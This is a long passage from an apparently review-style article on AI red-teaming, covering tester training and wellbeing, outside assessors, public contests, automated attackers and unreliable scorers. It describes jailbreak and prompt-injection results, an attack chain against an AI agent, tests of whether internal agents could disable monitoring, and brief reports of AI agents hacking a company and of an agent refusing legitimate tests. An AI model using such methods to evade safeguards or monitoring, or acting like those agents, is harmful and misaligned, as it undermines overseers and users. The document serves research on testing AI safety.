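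Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that frameworks of standard terms are often too restrictive, and they encourage other teams to use only the parts that help. Red-teamers need room to record unfamiliar failures, because finding them is much of the purpose of red-teaming.

### Do instructions and templates help?

Most testers get written instructions even if they get no other training. A 2026 study by Feffer and colleagues offers some evidence about how to write them, although its testers were language models. The researchers took five templates that organisations including Anthropic and Meta had used with people and rewrote each to name a harm at three levels of detail. From least to most specific, the versions might name physical harm, loss of life, and instructions for making a particular poison.

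The vaguest and the most specific instructions both produced more successful attacks than those in between. Short and long instructions did better than medium-length ones. Success rates were higher when instructions included examples and lower when they explicitly defined harm.

The result on detail is stronger than those on length, examples and definitions, because the researchers deliberately varied detail within each template. The other three mostly came with the original templates, so some other feature of a template may explain their apparent effects. Dropping definitions just to raise the success rate would be a mistake, because testers who don't know what counts as harm may report more trivial successes.

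Research with people has been less informative about training. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a trial of a support tool with 11 professionals who already tested generative AI. They spent about ten minutes rewriting three starting prompts by hand, then tried automated help based on risk categories, and finally help based on personas, which are descriptions of imagined users. The sessions became steadily more complex, so practice could explain part of any improvement. The trial is also a poor guide to whether a template can turn a beginner into a useful tester, because the participants were already experienced. In the earlier jailbreaking study by Yu and colleagues, which included novices, help from ChatGPT had no significant effect.

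### Courses, certificates and competitions

Universities and professional conferences have begun to teach red-teaming. Indicator's guide is by someone who built a red team at Google and taught a course called Red Teaming 101 at Cornell Tech. *DAMAGeR* (Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini, 2025) outlines a conference tutorial on manual and automated methods. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 workshop that brought researchers and practitioners together to plan shared aids such as scenario libraries and role prompts. A newcomer could learn a method and some vocabulary from any of these, but would still need practice on real systems.

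Competitions give red teamers some practice, and developers also find outside testers through them and through open calls. *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, by Bozdemir and Bertollo, describes a ten-day contest run by two security companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part in its 11 challenges, which involved manipulating a model's output or extracting sensitive data. A high score is direct evidence of those skills but no evidence of the medical knowledge needed to spot a wrong dose in a model's answer.

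A professional certificate may confirm that its holder has completed a syllabus or passed an exam, but employers need to know whether certificate holders find more serious failures than people with similar experience who don't have one. Researchers could test this with a blind comparison like the one suggested earlier for doctors and laypeople. The large crowd study by Ganguli and colleagues couldn't link performance to qualifications because its workers were anonymous.

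A short trial task can easily mislead an employer about which candidate is better. Suppose one candidate succeeds in 10% of attempts and another in 5%, and each gets 20 independent attempts. The better candidate will have more successes only about 61% of the time. They will tie about 21% of the time, and the weaker candidate will win about 17% of the time. With 200 attempts each, the better candidate comes out ahead about 96% of the time. An employer who can run only a short trial would learn more by reading the conversations and asking candidates to explain which answers worried them than by counting successes.

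### What the work does to testers

Red teamers often have to help make disturbing material, sometimes while pretending to be someone who would want it, whereas content moderators review material that other people have made. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that the job requires an "antagonistic imagination" and that there was little empirical research on its psychological effects.

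In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (*AURA*, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and they interviewed 22. Only nine survey respondents did any red-teaming, and five of those also did other content work.

Those nine spent a median of 15 hours a week with potentially harmful content, in stretches of about an hour and a half a day. Most of the full sample spent 30 to 40 hours a week. Across all 67, people with more weekly exposure reported worse sleep (correlation about 0.36), as did people with longer unbroken stretches (0.43). These correlations are moderate, and a single survey can't establish that the exposure caused the bad sleep. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average.

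The interviews suggest that red-teaming can cause its own kind of distress. One participant read white supremacist blogs to learn the writers' language, then took it back to the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. The researchers call this moral injury, the distress of having acted against one's own beliefs.

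Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that knowing the other party is a machine doesn't fully protect the tester. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants showed signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a computer-generated learner, even though they knew she wasn't real. The response was weaker but still present when she communicated only by text. A laboratory session is very different from a job, though, and other evidence suggests milder effects. Pendse and colleagues note that testers in Anthropic's study felt positive about their tasks. When Zhang and colleagues presented their findings to 14 content workers, moral injury was among the problems the workers were least inclined to recognise, although only one of them identified as an AI tester.

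The work clearly distresses some people, but nobody can tell from these samples how many. The work may also affect testers' findings. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees said that becoming hardened to harmful content could cloud their judgement. A hardened tester might rate a seriously harmful answer as routine.

Teams that recruit people because they belong to a group under attack risk harming those recruits. One interviewee wanted a diverse team but worried about the long-term effect on colleagues who repeatedly read insults about themselves. Their knowledge makes them good judges of hate speech but also exposes them to more of the harm, so it would be unfair to send them every case.

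### Protection, and reasons to stay

Pendse and colleagues look to other professions for ways to protect red teamers. Actors use "de-roling", a deliberate routine for leaving a character behind, and discuss afterwards how the part felt. Similarly, a red teamer who works from home could use a separate computer profile for attacks and close it at the end of a session. Managers of social workers can vary the cases each worker handles. Some war photographers limit their exposure to disturbing images and write down their own warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines.

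Pendse and colleagues did not test these proposals for red teamers. The closest evidence they cite concerns content moderators. In one study, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, as were those who had mental-health services available. Using the services made no significant difference, perhaps because the people who sought help were more distressed to begin with.

Some red teamers have used workplace measures to protect their wellbeing. All the respondents in the survey by Zhang and colleagues said they had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it. Across the full sample, people who had used it rated its usefulness 3.9 out of 5, slightly below disconnecting from work at 4.1. Access may be less even than the survey suggests, since one interviewee said wellbeing sessions were not open to vendors' staff. Microsoft says red teams need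 mental-health resources and processes that let testers step away, but it reports no results for them.

One interviewee preferred sending harmful prompts from a prepared list because it was reassuring not to have written them. A fixed list has the same drawback as a benchmark, so a team might use lists for routine checks and have red teamers write original attacks only in shorter sessions.

People who see no future in the job may leave even if they are supported. A content worker told Zhang and colleagues that there was no promotion or career path, and the way to grow was to learn a new skill and leave. A red teamer said that people noticed the work only when something went wrong. Red teams were also struggling with their workload, and one team was always overbooked. Practitioners interviewed in China for *Organization Matters* also described junior staffing and a lack of support.

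Zhang and colleagues recommend honest job descriptions, defined career paths and regular updates on what the work has achieved. A red teamer might hear, for example, which safeguard the product team added after her report. Contractors need more, because they often lack health benefits and confidentiality agreements can make it risky to talk about the job. Pendse and colleagues suggest a professional body, modelled on actors' unions, that could negotiate time for recovery and help with healthcare.

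Even a good career programme can fail if employers measure workers by their production hours. One content worker said they would be less likely to attend a development event, however useful, because it would reduce their assigned production hours. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended that employers set aside time for career development at least once a month.

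## When should outsiders do the testing?

Outsiders can bring knowledge that a company's own red team lacks, and they usually have less reason to hope the tests find nothing. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 98% agreed that developers should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. The statement is easy to agree with because it leaves open which outsiders to invite and what they may see or publish.

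The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside assessment helps most when a model is close to a dangerous level of capability, when a developer introduces a new kind of safeguard, or when the tests need specialised or classified knowledge. It adds that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

The table compares four sources of outside expertise. Most of the terms come from arrangements at OpenAI, which has published parts of its contracts.

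| | Contracted specialists | Government institutes | Embedded assessors | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they add | Knowledge of a field | Security expertise, including national security | A view of internal systems | Numbers and variety |
| Access | Whichever versions the developer chooses | Can include prototypes and internal monitors | Can include code, training records and staff | Usually a finished model or product |
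| Independence | The developer selects them and sets the scope | Public employees, but the developer takes part voluntarily | Separate organisations that negotiate the scope with the developer | Organisers and sponsors set the tasks |
| Confidentiality | Non-disclosure agreement | High, since they see unreleased safeguards | High, sometimes with escorts and company devices | Low |
| Pay | Offered to all, and some decline it | Government salaries | Varies, and METR took none for one investigation | None, or prizes |
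| Publication | Needs the developer's written approval | Institutes and companies publish summaries | Negotiated case by case, with redactions | Organisers publish overall results |

### Specialists on contract

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company organises the work. The white paper gives examples of what testers found but no figures on how often outsiders caught something that staff had missed, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI uses outside testers than of how much they help.

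OpenAI starts with a threat model and chooses outside testers to suit it. Its staff set the first priorities because they have seen early test results and know which abilities to expect. The outsiders then refine or widen the list. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI cared more about experience with misleading images and with bias in how pictures represent people. It also considers testers' languages, location, age, gender and education.

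In 2023 OpenAI invited applications to a Red Teaming Network, a standing list of experts it could call on throughout a model's development instead of recruiting new ones before each launch. It looked for applicants with expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, but didn't require technical skill or experience with AI. A member might work only five to ten hours a year, which is enough time to judge some answers about medicine or election law but not to become good at attacking models.

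Specialists' results depend heavily on which version of a model they test. A version without safeguards can expose unfamiliar risks and give an idea of what the model can do, but it is harder to use, may not show the model's full abilities, and behaves differently from the public product. Adding refusals lets testers try to bypass them, and adding filters brings the system closer to the final product, though it may still lack the monitoring and account bans that users would face. Only the released product includes all of these safeguards, but by then users are already exposed to any flaws.

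A doctor who tests an early version of the medical chatbot might report a dangerous answer that a filter added later would have blocked. OpenAI's staff would call the finding obsolete. The doctor might reply that filters fail, and that the company should know what the chatbot would say when they do. Both have a point, so the report needs to state which safeguards were active.

OpenAI usually asks testers to submit the prompt and answer, or the whole conversation, with the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating. Staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the case. If none does, they may write a new one or change how the model should behave. For example, outsiders who tested GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. OpenAI used their recordings to develop safeguards and tests for this behavior.

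Ahmad and colleagues describe several drawbacks of outside testing. Many smaller organisations cannot afford it, and its results go out of date as the system changes. A tester who discovers a new jailbreak may leak it. Early access can also give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business, which is a problem for a company that asks for testers without conflicts of interest.

Testing better models requires more knowledgeable people, and this is the drawback most likely to grow. A general practitioner can spot a wrong dose of paracetamol but might not be able to judge a detailed answer about a rare cancer. As models improve, fewer people can recognise their subtle mistakes, and those who can are more expensive and may have only a few hours a year to spare.

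### Who decides what specialists can publish

Ahmad and colleagues say independent experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. That is only partly true if the developer chooses the experts, pays them and controls what they publish.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes some of the terms for outside assessors. The company offers all of them payment or free use of its models, and some decline. Payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the contract excerpts treat the assessors' own work as confidential. They may use it for research and academic publication, but must first submit the text for OpenAI's written approval.

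OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Several assessors have published reports after such a review, including METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. However, the published excerpts do not limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusing publication.

A developer that controls which reports are published can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose assessors complete 20 reports, ten of which describe serious problems. If the developer approves all ten favourable reports but only four of the unfavourable ones, 29% of the published reports will describe serious problems, when the true share is half. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, but outsiders couldn't detect it from the published reports.

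Sometimes outsiders are more useful as reviewers than as testers. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, which let anyone run and modify the models, OpenAI trained versions to be as dangerous as it could make them. Few outsiders had the equipment or skill to repeat this, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the training process in response and published its reasons for rejecting the recommendations it didn't adopt. The assessors still had to rely on OpenAI's own experiments.

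### Government institutes

Government testers can combine skills that a developer might otherwise have to hire separately. The clearest published example comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In July 2025, its staff red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and a computer for a user.

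OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI used early access to learn how a product worked, then later attacked the released version. The team found two new security flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. It then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combined attack got past the protections about half the time.

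An attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

This is one case, and the account comes mainly from OpenAI, whose product had the flaws, although NIST has confirmed that CAISI helped the company identify security issues. Nobody gave the same product to a team of conventional security specialists for comparison. Still, the order of events is informative, because the same people first judged the flaws harmless and changed their minds only after considering how someone could manipulate the agent. A company that had separate teams review its software flaws and its jailbreaks might have classified both as minor.

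The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025, a team with expertise in both AI red-teaming and biosecurity tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The two organisations met roughly once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the vulnerabilities involved how OpenAI had configured the whole product, and tests of the model alone would not have revealed them.

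UK AISI had far more access than a real attacker. It could use model variants that answer harmful requests, read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switch off some safeguards to test others. OpenAI also disabled the system that would have banned UK AISI's accounts. This access made finding flaws faster, but some would have been much harder for a real attacker to find. By the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Developing a universal jailbreak triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried.

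Government staff aren't paid by the developer, but they rely on it for access because these agreements are voluntary. Their employers may also have more than one aim. UK AISI, for example, says it tests safeguards both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help leading developers improve their security. Those aims usually fit together, but they could conflict if officials wanted to publish a finding that would embarrass a company whose next model they hoped to test.

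Outside testing can also create risks. OpenAI later disclosed that in July 2026 UK AISI stopped a set of evaluations of OpenAI models after detecting unusual data transfers.

### Assessors inside the company

Someone with access only to the public product can't find out how a developer supervises the AI agents its own staff use. An embedded assessor works on the developer's premises or inside its systems and can examine that supervision directly.

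METR (2026) stress-tested Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents early in the year. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and some METR staff received a redacted copy. METR published more of the findings in May.

Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, each sent one researcher to find out how much of the internal agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether the agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring. The two could examine OpenAI's code, internal documents and monitor configuration, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several new vulnerabilities.

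According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both researchers had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those removals. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Outside readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's account for the most important question, whether the system is now safe.

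METR has worked under better publication terms elsewhere. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, unless the text notes otherwise, the companies held back nothing else important to METR's conclusions. The promise is modest, but readers can learn from it whether the missing material would have changed those conclusions.

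Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) include a similar statement in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, their report on how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, according to a passage quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

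The right to publish freely is less useful to assessors who haven't had time to read the evidence, and time was the three investigators' main problem. They spent six days on site, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI had at first given them only two. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

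### The agreements of November 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI linked the work to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and leading AI companies, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Much of the work goes beyond red-teaming, since the assessors will also examine training records and review OpenAI's own tests.

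Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed published terms. Under these terms, six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

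*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes further terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way.

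Suppose an engineer mentions that her team skipped a safety test. If the test records confirmed this, Apollo could report it. If no record existed and OpenAI declined to confirm her account, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and that this limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but is least helpful for undocumented problems.

The other three organisations have different tasks:

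- METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments. The two have also agreed in outline to a second, broader test of monitoring.
- Transluce will spend about six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to check models' behaviour after training. It can't publicly share results about models that exist only inside the company.
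- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings.

Goodfire's task looks much like contract work to thezvi, and the description fits. Helping a developer fix its models is useful, but it differs from telling the public whether those models are safe.

Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with anyone the company hasn't approved. None of the assessors can read internal Slack messages, where employees might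 discuss problems that never reach a formal report.

Mother Jones argues that an investigation isn't independent when its subject has the final say on so much of it. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms it criticises also appear in other accounts. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, says that shortly before he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company for small improvements in access, even though Altman had made his promise by then.

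OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Companies have reason to worry that an assessor who has seen a developer's training methods could take them to a rival.

That worry justifies some redactions and controls on devices. It is a weaker reason to keep assessors away from particular employees, since a confidentiality agreement can cover conversations as well as code. More time also wouldn't fill the gap that thezvi points out, which is that none of the four organisations has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

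### The public

Public exercises can attract far more testers than a developer could hire. At the DEF CON event in August 2023, 2,244 people had more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models, according to Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped to organise it. Sessions lasted 50 minutes, so if everyone used one full session, the total was about 1,870 hours, more than 12 times what Anthropic's biosecurity specialists spent. But 50 minutes is too short for anyone to pursue a difficult risk.

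In DEF CON's 2024 exercise, 495 hackers tested a single open model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers paid cash for reports showing that the model's documentation needed to change. The panel that judged the reports included people from the model's safety programme, so a successful tester could see a result beyond a place on a leaderboard.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs a permanent version of this kind of contest, an online Arena where anyone can attack models for prizes. In one competition in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. That is only about 3%, but an attacker may need only one success. The Arena is a good way to test whether a safeguard can withstand many determined people, but it is unlikely to uncover harms that its organisers haven't offered a prize for.

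Data & Society, the research institute that published Singh and colleagues' work, criticises public red-teaming because the public may get to test only finished systems. By then the developer has decided what to build, for whom and with which data, and has spent money on those decisions. Testers can report that a chatbot insults them, but they have little chance to argue that nobody should have built it. In the six cases that Feffer and colleagues surveyed in 2024, no developer withheld its model because of what red-teaming found, which fits this criticism.

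There are good reasons to keep the public away from some unfinished models. A version without safeguards could help someone do harm, and Ahmad and colleagues point out that flaws in an early version may disappear before release. A late test also covers the product that people will use. The public can still comment on a plan without access to a model, and Ahmad and colleagues also say that developers should do more to include public views in decisions about how models should behave.

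A company building the medical chatbot could show a dozen patients a two-page description of it before writing any code. If one of them pointed out the risk of a shared phone, the company could decide not to store conversations on the phone, which would be much cheaper than redesigning the app after a public contest exposed the problem.

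## How far can automated tools replace human expertise?

A member of OpenAI's expert network might work for the company five hours a year, while a program can send a chatbot thousands of test questions in an afternoon. Developers therefore have good reason to automate as much red-teaming as they can.

Most automated red-teaming repeats a loop. One language model writes a test input, the target model answers, and a scorer, usually another model, decides whether the answer counts as a failure. The program then uses the scores to produce the next inputs, for example by showing the attacking model which earlier attempts came closest to causing a failure.

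People still choose the threat model, define what counts as a failure and often supply the first examples. They also have to check the scorer against human judgement and interpret the results. With the medical chatbot, the loop could produce ten thousand questions about children's medicines, but a pharmacist would have to supply or check the correct doses. A scorer that flagged only rude or forbidden content would miss every wrong dose.

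Feffer and colleagues' 2026 study of red-teaming instructions found that organisers tend to give human testers field-specific tasks that draw on their expertise, while instructions for machines usually target harm in general. Some of these instructions assign the attacking model an expert role, but this doesn't give it knowledge it lacks.

### DeepMind's test of Gopher

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used DeepMind's Gopher model to write half a million questions for a chatbot version of Gopher. A smaller model flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive. The Frontier Model Forum later described the study as producing about 500,000 questions "that elicited offensive responses", which overstates the number of failures by a factor of about 27.

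The researchers then trained the attacking model by rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well. A less aggressive version produced questions about as varied and effective as those paid human testers had written for an earlier dataset.

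People and the model also found different failures. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human dataset. That dataset had only about 2,600 opening questions, so its small size may explain some of the difference. But the questions also differed in style, with about 36% of the human ones being offensive themselves, compared with at most 19% of the model's. The model was therefore better at showing how the chatbot might insult a polite user.

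The method still relied on people. The scorer was trained on the human dataset. When the researchers asked the model to list groups the chatbot might insult, its suggestions included gnomes and people who like brunch. Perez and colleagues recommended using automated red-teaming alongside manual testing.

### Machines against people

Dreadnode, a security company that develops automated red-teaming tools, runs Crucible, a website where players try to get protected language models to reveal secrets. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible puzzles. Players who used any automation on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

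The researchers work for Dreadnode. Their comparison can't separate the effect of automation from the kind of player who uses it. Someone who can write a script to attack a model is probably more skilled and determined than the average user, and 41% of users never solved anything. The researchers also sorted sessions partly by volume, labelling those with more than 1,000 requests automated and those with ten or fewer manual, so the automated group was partly selected for persistence. But players tended to automate the puzzles that were too hard to solve quickly by hand, which would lower the automated success rate.

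Crucible also suits machines because a program can check immediately whether a player has found the secret. Nobody needs medical or legal knowledge to recognise a success, so we can learn little from the results about harms that only an expert would notice.

People outperformed an automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. The researchers attacked 12 published defences with automated methods and held a competition with more than 500 participants. Both the participants and an automated search attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in all 29, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

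This compares a crowd with a single run of a program. If 300 people each had a 1% chance of beating a scenario, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. The comparison with individuals is much closer. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the search beat the other two people. Nasr and colleagues think the search would improve considerably with several independent runs per scenario.

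Automated attackers have improved since then. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacking model that OpenAI trained against a varied group of defending models as they learned to resist it. They tested it on scenarios from a 2025 contest in which people had planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read. GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model, roughly matched the human attackers when it had to write a single attack without testing it first. GPT-Red, which could test its attacks on the target and revise them, substantially outperformed the human attackers.

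Although OpenAI both built GPT-Red and ran the evaluation, the result is good evidence that a machine can now beat contest participants at a well-defined attack. But people had devised the scenarios and chosen the goals, and Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may still find situations or classes of attack that GPT-Red has missed. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as the Gopher attacker had with invisibility. Training against many defenders made its attacks more varied.

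Experts can also make automated testing more productive. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 67 attack components assembled for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts put together. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biology or cybersecurity.

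| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On the two weaker models, an expert combination was about 12 and 26 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak. But experts and random search did best in the same fields. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise made attacks on known weak points more effective but did not uncover different kinds of weakness. Random search is also a weak baseline, because it doesn't use the target's answers to improve its attacks. An automated attacker like GPT-Red might close much of the gap.

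### One operator and 674 attacks

Dreadnode has since built an AI agent that runs most of a red-teaming exercise. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a test in which one operator stated the goals in ordinary language. The agent chose the attack methods, ran them, scored the answers and organised the results. It completed 674 attacks in about three hours against Llama Scout, a mid-sized model that Meta released in April 2025. Dreadnode reports a success rate of 85%.

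That rate doesn't match the paper's own breakdown of the attacks, which lists 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. Full jailbreaks make up 59.5% of the attacks, or 62.5% with the partial ones included. The 85% figure matches a different count, 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks. That is 152 more than the full and partial jailbreaks combined, and the paper lists exactly 152 findings of low severity, so the headline rate seems to include 152 refusals.

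The same language model also wrote the attacks and judged the answers. Dheekonda and colleagues subtitle their paper "From Weeks to Hours", but no expert team did the same job for comparison, and they say a comprehensive assessment would still take days. The test is decent evidence that one person can run hundreds of attacks without writing code, but weak evidence about how the agent compares with an expert or how it would do against a leading model of 2026.

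The agent can also refuse to set up legitimate tests, a limitation that matters for the most dangerous subjects. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that Dheekonda has seen this happen when the model running the agent classified the operator's request as harmful.

### When the scorer is wrong

Suppose a red team collects 10,000 answers, of which 200 (2%) are harmful. Its automated scorer catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 180 harmful answers and 490 harmless ones. A team that trusted the scorer would report a failure rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

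Experts therefore need to review the 670 flagged answers, which would take about 22 hours at two minutes each. The scorer also missed 20 harmful answers, which are harder to find because they are scattered among the 9,330 it passed. An expert who read 500 of those at random would expect to find about one of the 20.

False alarms take up a larger share of the flags as the target model gets safer, even if the scorer stays equally accurate:

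| Harmful answers in 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 20 | 18 | 499 | 3% |

Real scorers differ widely in how many harmful answers they catch. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested several on 596 answers that people had already labelled. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, and about 84% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general-purpose chat models caught between 6% and 65%. A developer could therefore make a model look much safer just by changing the scorer.

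*JailMeter* (2026) compared eight methods of scoring jailbreaks. One method caught almost 99% of successful jailbreaks, but only 29% of the answers it flagged were successful jailbreaks. It tended to count any answer that began by agreeing to help, whether or not the content did what the attacker wanted. This is the same problem as the bomb-making instructions that would never work. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) finds that reported success can depend more on the scorer than on the attack, though it tested only small models.

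An automated attacker that learns from a flawed scorer can learn to exploit its flaws. Nasr and colleagues saw one raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defence. They checked their automated attacks by hand, and human judges settled appeals in the competition because the automatic scoring sometimes failed. When OpenAI reran the 2025 contest's human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, the scorer reported one success, but human inspection showed that it was a mistake.

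### Which expertise becomes more valuable

Automated tools let more people carry out familiar attacks. An operator no longer needs to remember dozens of techniques or write a program to combine them, and a team can cheaply repeat the attacks after each update. A good tool might also spare specialists like Anthropic's biosecurity experts from learning jailbreaking, though none of these studies tested this. Attackers can make the same savings. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by random search costs about $58.

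The ability to invent new attacks is still valuable. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people outperform his company's agent at long chains of reasoning, social manipulation that depends heavily on context, and attacks on new kinds of system with little history to learn from. This is one developer's opinion, but he has a commercial reason to say the opposite. His view also fits what is known about GPT-Red, which did best on a task that people had already defined.

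Automated tools produce many more findings, which makes judging them more valuable. Dreadnode's agent reported 232 critical findings in its three-hour test. It gave its maximum score of 1.0 to both detailed self-harm instructions and a job advertisement with gendered language, although it put the advertisement in a lower severity class. The score measures how fully the tested model complied, so someone who understands the product and its users still has to decide what to fix first.

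Domain experts are likely to become the bottleneck, because judging more capable models requires more knowledge. A doctor with ten hours available should probably spend them defining what counts as a dangerous answer, checking samples of the scorer's decisions and reading the most serious cases. At two minutes per answer, she could review only 300 of the 670 flagged answers in the earlier example, and a faster attacking model would increase the number waiting for review.

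## At which stage does red-teaming help most?

A company that can afford ten hours of a doctor's time has to choose when to use them. While the company is still planning its medical chatbot, the doctor could persuade it to leave out advice on children's doses, but there would be no chatbot answers for her to judge. In the week before launch, she could read the answers patients will get. By then the company has paid for the data, trained the model and announced a date, so it is more likely to add a warning than to remove the advice on doses.

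Findings from an early test are easier to act on, because less work depends on the part that has to change. Late tests resemble real use more closely, so more of their findings will matter to users. The table shows this trade-off at each stage from design to release. Internal use comes before the finished product because a developer's staff may start using a model while others are still building on it.

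| Stage | What a team can test | What it can't see yet | Who it needs | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
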